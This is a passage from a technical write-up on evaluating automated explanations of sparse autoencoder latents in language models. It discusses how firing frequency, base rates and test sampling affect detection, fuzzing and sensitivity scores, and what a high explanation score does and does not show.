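The detection and fuzzing tests used 100 passages where the latent fired, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest firings, and 100 where it did not. Guessing would score about 0.5.

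The same description can score well on one test and poorly on another. One latent fired mostly on "is" in phrases like "this is needed", and Llama described it as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" clearly fits it, but only 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain a linking verb whether or not the latent fires.

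### Which latents get a score at all?

Paulo and colleagues compare dictionaries of different widths for Gemma 2 9B, though they do not break their scores down by firing frequency. The median detection score was 0.74 with 131,000 latents and 0.70 with 16,000. The two sets of dictionaries had a similar L0, so the average latent in the wider ones fired about an eighth as often, yet the wider dictionaries' explanations scored slightly higher.

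This comparison is weak evidence about the rarest latents. In the wider dictionaries, 30% of latents fired at most 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. Writing an explanation and scoring it on separate passages takes 140 firing examples, and many of these latents had fewer. This was partly due to the choice of text. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, the two shares fell to 15% and 1%.

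Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, needed fewer examples because they did not use descriptions of the latents. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fired and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, sensitivity was almost unrelated to firing frequency (a correlation of −0.06), so rarer latents fired on the new passages about as reliably as common ones.

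But they included only latents with at least 15 firing examples in 2 million tokens. They also required each latent to fire on at least 90% of its own examples after those examples were shortened. Their filtering excluded 79% of the latents in dictionaries with a million latents and 51% in those with 65,000.

The table shows how many times a latent at the edge of coverage would fire in such samples, assuming that the rule for Sonnet also holds for Gemma, that nearly all latents are alive, and that the latent fires only on its concept.

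| Dictionary | Tokens sampled | Firing examples needed | Expected firings at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 10 million | 140 | 610 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 10 million | 140 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents | 2 million | 15 | 31 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 1 million latents | 2 million | 15 | 2 |

In the widest dictionary of each study, the latents that matter most for the threshold would not have qualified.

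Other evidence on frequency is indirect. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that latents found in more training runs had higher detection scores. The rarest latents appeared in only one run, but many that fired often did too, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in scores is due to rarity.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares latents from different frequency bands in a model that predicts protein structures. Almost no latent in the high-frequency band was clearly interpretable. Among 141 latents from a lower band, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, 61 passed a statistical test for being more interpretable than chance. Neither band included the rarest fifth of latents.

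### Sensitive latents and well-explained latents

A good explanation score does not guarantee that a latent fires reliably on its concept. Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were at fault, human raters compared 62 passages on which the latent failed to fire with real examples. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the real ones, compared with 83% of passages on which the latent did fire.

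Sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline remained after the researchers reweighted the latents so that every dictionary had the same mix of firing frequencies, so rarity doesn't explain it, at least among latents common enough to test. Absorption probably contributes, but sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, which have much less absorption.

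This test shows whether a latent fires on text that resembles its examples, but not how often it fires on other text.

### How rarity inflates a score

Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and its description catches 99% of those firings while wrongly flagging 1% of all other tokens. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firing and non-firing tokens, is 99%. In 10 million tokens of ordinary text, the latent fires 100 times, and the description catches 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 tokens on which the latent doesn't fire, so the latent fires on only about 0.1% of the flagged tokens.

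The same error rates give very different results for more common latents:

| Latent fires on | Balanced accuracy | Flagged tokens that are right | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token in 10 | 99% | 92% | 0.95 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% | 0.66 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 9% | 0.17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.002 |

Judging whole passages helps only a little. If each of the rare latent's firings falls in a separate 32-token passage, it fires in one passage in 3,125. With the same error rates per passage, the latent fires in about 3% of the flagged passages.

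A test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages measures balanced accuracy, so it has this limitation. For half of the tokens it flags to be right, the rare latent's description can wrongly flag at most about one token in 100,000. A hundred non-firing passages contain only 3,200 tokens, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined this problem for 18 ways of scoring a description. In one test, they added random wrong labels to a unit's correct ones until twice as many inputs were labelled, which should lower a sound score. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 at any frequency. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.94 if the unit fires on a tenth of inputs, but only to 0.999995 if it fires on one in 100,000. In the opposite test, they removed half of the correct labels. Only five scores passed both tests: F1, correlation,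 cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Even correlation is less reliable if the sample is skewed. Researchers often compute simulation scores on a mixture of the strongest activations and random text. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled this way, correlation detected the added labels for only 60% of units, compared with nearly 100% on all the data.

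These scores are therefore especially lenient towards overly broad descriptions. Suppose a latent fires only on mentions of Lewisham, a London borough, and its description is "places in London". Random passages rarely mention London, so a model using this description would almost never be wrong about them. The description would get a nearly perfect detection score but would fail the test used on Sonnet, because it doesn't single out Lewisham. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the non-firing passages from latents with similar directions, which would include passages about other places in London.

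Some benchmarks have a different baseline problem. *SAEBench* (2025) scores a description by the share of 14 passages that a model classifies correctly. The latent fires on four of them, and the other ten are random. A rare latent will almost certainly not fire on the random ones, so a model that always predicts that the latent won't fire scores 71%.

Reporting scores separately for each frequency range would show such effects. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for the related question of how well a classifier can predict a latent's firings from an ordinary text embedding, because the baseline accuracy depends on how often the latent fires.

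### Why dense latents are hard to explain

An explainer sees few examples of a rare latent, but those few can cover much of what the latent does. If a latent fires 100 times in 10 million tokens, 40 examples are 40% of its firings. For a latent that fires on 30% of those tokens, 40 examples are about one firing in 75,000, and the strongest 40 may be quite unlike the rest. The first-token latent in GPT-2 Small is an extreme case. Most of its firings are weak ones on other tokens, so the description "first token of a text" fits its strongest examples perfectly but misses nearly all its other firings.

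Describing a latent from examples across its whole range of firing strengths, instead of only its strongest firings, can improve the description but sometimes makes it worse. Paulo and colleagues give an example of each. One latent's strongest firings suggested the concept of a buffer, and that description had a detection score of 0.74. A broader sample showed that the latent also fired on "buff" and "Buffy", and the new description scored 0.93. Another latent's strongest firings led to a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, but a broader sample produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

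Weak firings are harder to interpret even when nobody has to describe the pattern in words. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people four passages on which a latent fired with similar strength and one on which it did not fire, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly 65% of the time overall and 78% when the firings were among the strongest, compared with 20% for guessing. A language model's scores agreed closely with theirs (rank correlation 0.85). This method could help separate latents with no clear pattern from latents whose pattern the explainer failed to describe, but Paulo and Belrose do not report results by how often latents fire.

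Detection also works badly for dense latents because there are few passages in which they never fire. If a latent fires independently on one token in ten, only 3% of 32-token passages contain no firing. These passages may be unusual in other ways, which could make them too easy or too hard to recognise.

Some dense latents may have no description in terms of the text they fire on. In the final-layer dictionary that Sun and colleagues studied, about 40% of the dense latents belonged to the same group as the entropy latents. It was hard to see a pattern in the tokens that activated latents in this group. The tokens they promoted didn't help explain the latents either, since most were vocabulary items that the model had barely learned.

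### What does a high score show?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether explanation scores depend on the SAE having learned the right directions. They trained partly random SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder directions, and a third had decoder directions that could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also came close on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85) and on classifying text with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72).

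The rest of each SAE was still trained, which makes the result less damaging than it may sound. Even with a fixed decoder, the encoder can learn to fire on a coherent set of tokens. In the third version, a cosine of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, which is a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions. So latents can have clear descriptions even though their directions are largely arbitrary.

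Klotz and colleagues ran a similar check on image models, using untrained SAEs. Of the measures they compared, only their own two reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. One measures the match with human labels, and the other measures the response when a single attribute of an image changes.

Explanations of latents for single words are simpler to check, because the right description should usually contain the word. Cho and colleagues found that published explanations for GPT-2 Small contained the latent's top token for 64% of single-token latents and 8% of the others. The first figure rose to 81% with a stricter definition of single-token latents. An explanation of one of the other latents can be correct without containing the top token, because a latent for several related words can be described without naming any one of them. But the 64% suggests that explanations often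 miss or blur the concept even in what should be the easiest case, although some of the remaining 36% may be acceptable paraphrases.

An explanation's score also depends on which passages are in the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same latents while changing the text, the random sample, the model that wrote the explanations, or the wording. On both models they studied, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did.

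Consistent differences between latents accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores across random samples on one model and 7% on the other, even though detection was the most stable of the four scores. For simulation, they accounted for about none. The ten highest-scoring latents in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten highest in another. Rewording an explanation affected scores much less than resampling did, except for fuzzing scores, which were unreliable under every change.

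This instability was not visible in the average scores. On Pythia-160M, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four kinds of text. Each text sample contained only 320,000 tokens, so a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about three times per sample. Scores for rare latents are therefore probably especially unstable, although van der Ben and colleagues did not test this separately.

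Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reaches a compatible conclusion about averages over many latents. When he ran SAEBench's explanation test five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, the average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. A difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least about 0.016. By that standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 for the partly random SAEs is probably real, though Korznikov and colleagues measured it only once and with a different version of the test.

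Explanation scores may average out to a repeatable number and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could not check them against known features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe. The scores also could not distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs from one another, given the noise of training. Two other measures in the suite did worse, falling as an SAE trained for longer. One of them tests how well switching off latents removes unwanted correlations. Its unreliability may be why it gave Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso a result they could not explain in their work on hedging. Classifying text with a few latents on 113 datasets was the most reliable measure.

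### Could explanations create the threshold?

Ignoring broad latents that pass by mistake, the share of concepts that pass a description test is the share with a dedicated latent multiplied by the chance that the explainer describes such a latent correctly. If that chance were 64% for every concept, at most 64% of even the most common concepts could pass. But in the Sonnet study, frequent elements almost always had a latent. Explanation errors must therefore have been uncommon for frequent concepts, and they could produce a threshold only if they became more common as concepts got rarer.

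The threshold frequency fell roughly in proportion to the number of alive latents in the three dictionaries. A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens is above the threshold in the largest dictionary and well below it in the smallest, although Sonnet wrote the explanations for both. If Sonnet were simply worse at describing rare concepts, the threshold would be at the same frequency in all three.

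Explanations may also be bad for the rarest latents in each dictionary, whatever their absolute frequency. These latents get the fewest training updates, so they may fire more erratically and get vaguer descriptions. This effect would move with the threshold as dictionary size changes. If only 64% of the latents near the threshold got a correct description, a measured coverage of 50% would mean a true coverage of 78%. On the S-shaped curve with a steepness $\beta$ between 1 and 2, the true 50% point would be at a frequency 1.9 to 3.6 times lower than the measured one. That would noticeably shift the threshold, but not change how it depends on dictionary size.

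Explanations can also lead to overestimates of coverage if they make some broad or erratic latents look specific. The base-rate problem did not affect the Sonnet result directly, because the rater judged the content of the explanations and did not use their scores.

It could affect a replication on an open model, which would probably rely on automated scores. A pipeline that needs 140 firing examples from 10 million tokens cannot score a latent that fires less than once in 71,000 tokens. In a dictionary with many more than 71,000 alive latents, the apparent threshold would therefore reflect the sample of text and would stop changing as the dictionary grew. To avoid this, a replication could collect the same number of examples for every concept from text chosen to mention it, include closely related concepts among the non-firing passages, and report F1 at the concept's natural frequency. Repeating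 the test on SAEs with frozen random decoders would show whether the threshold depends on learning the right directions.
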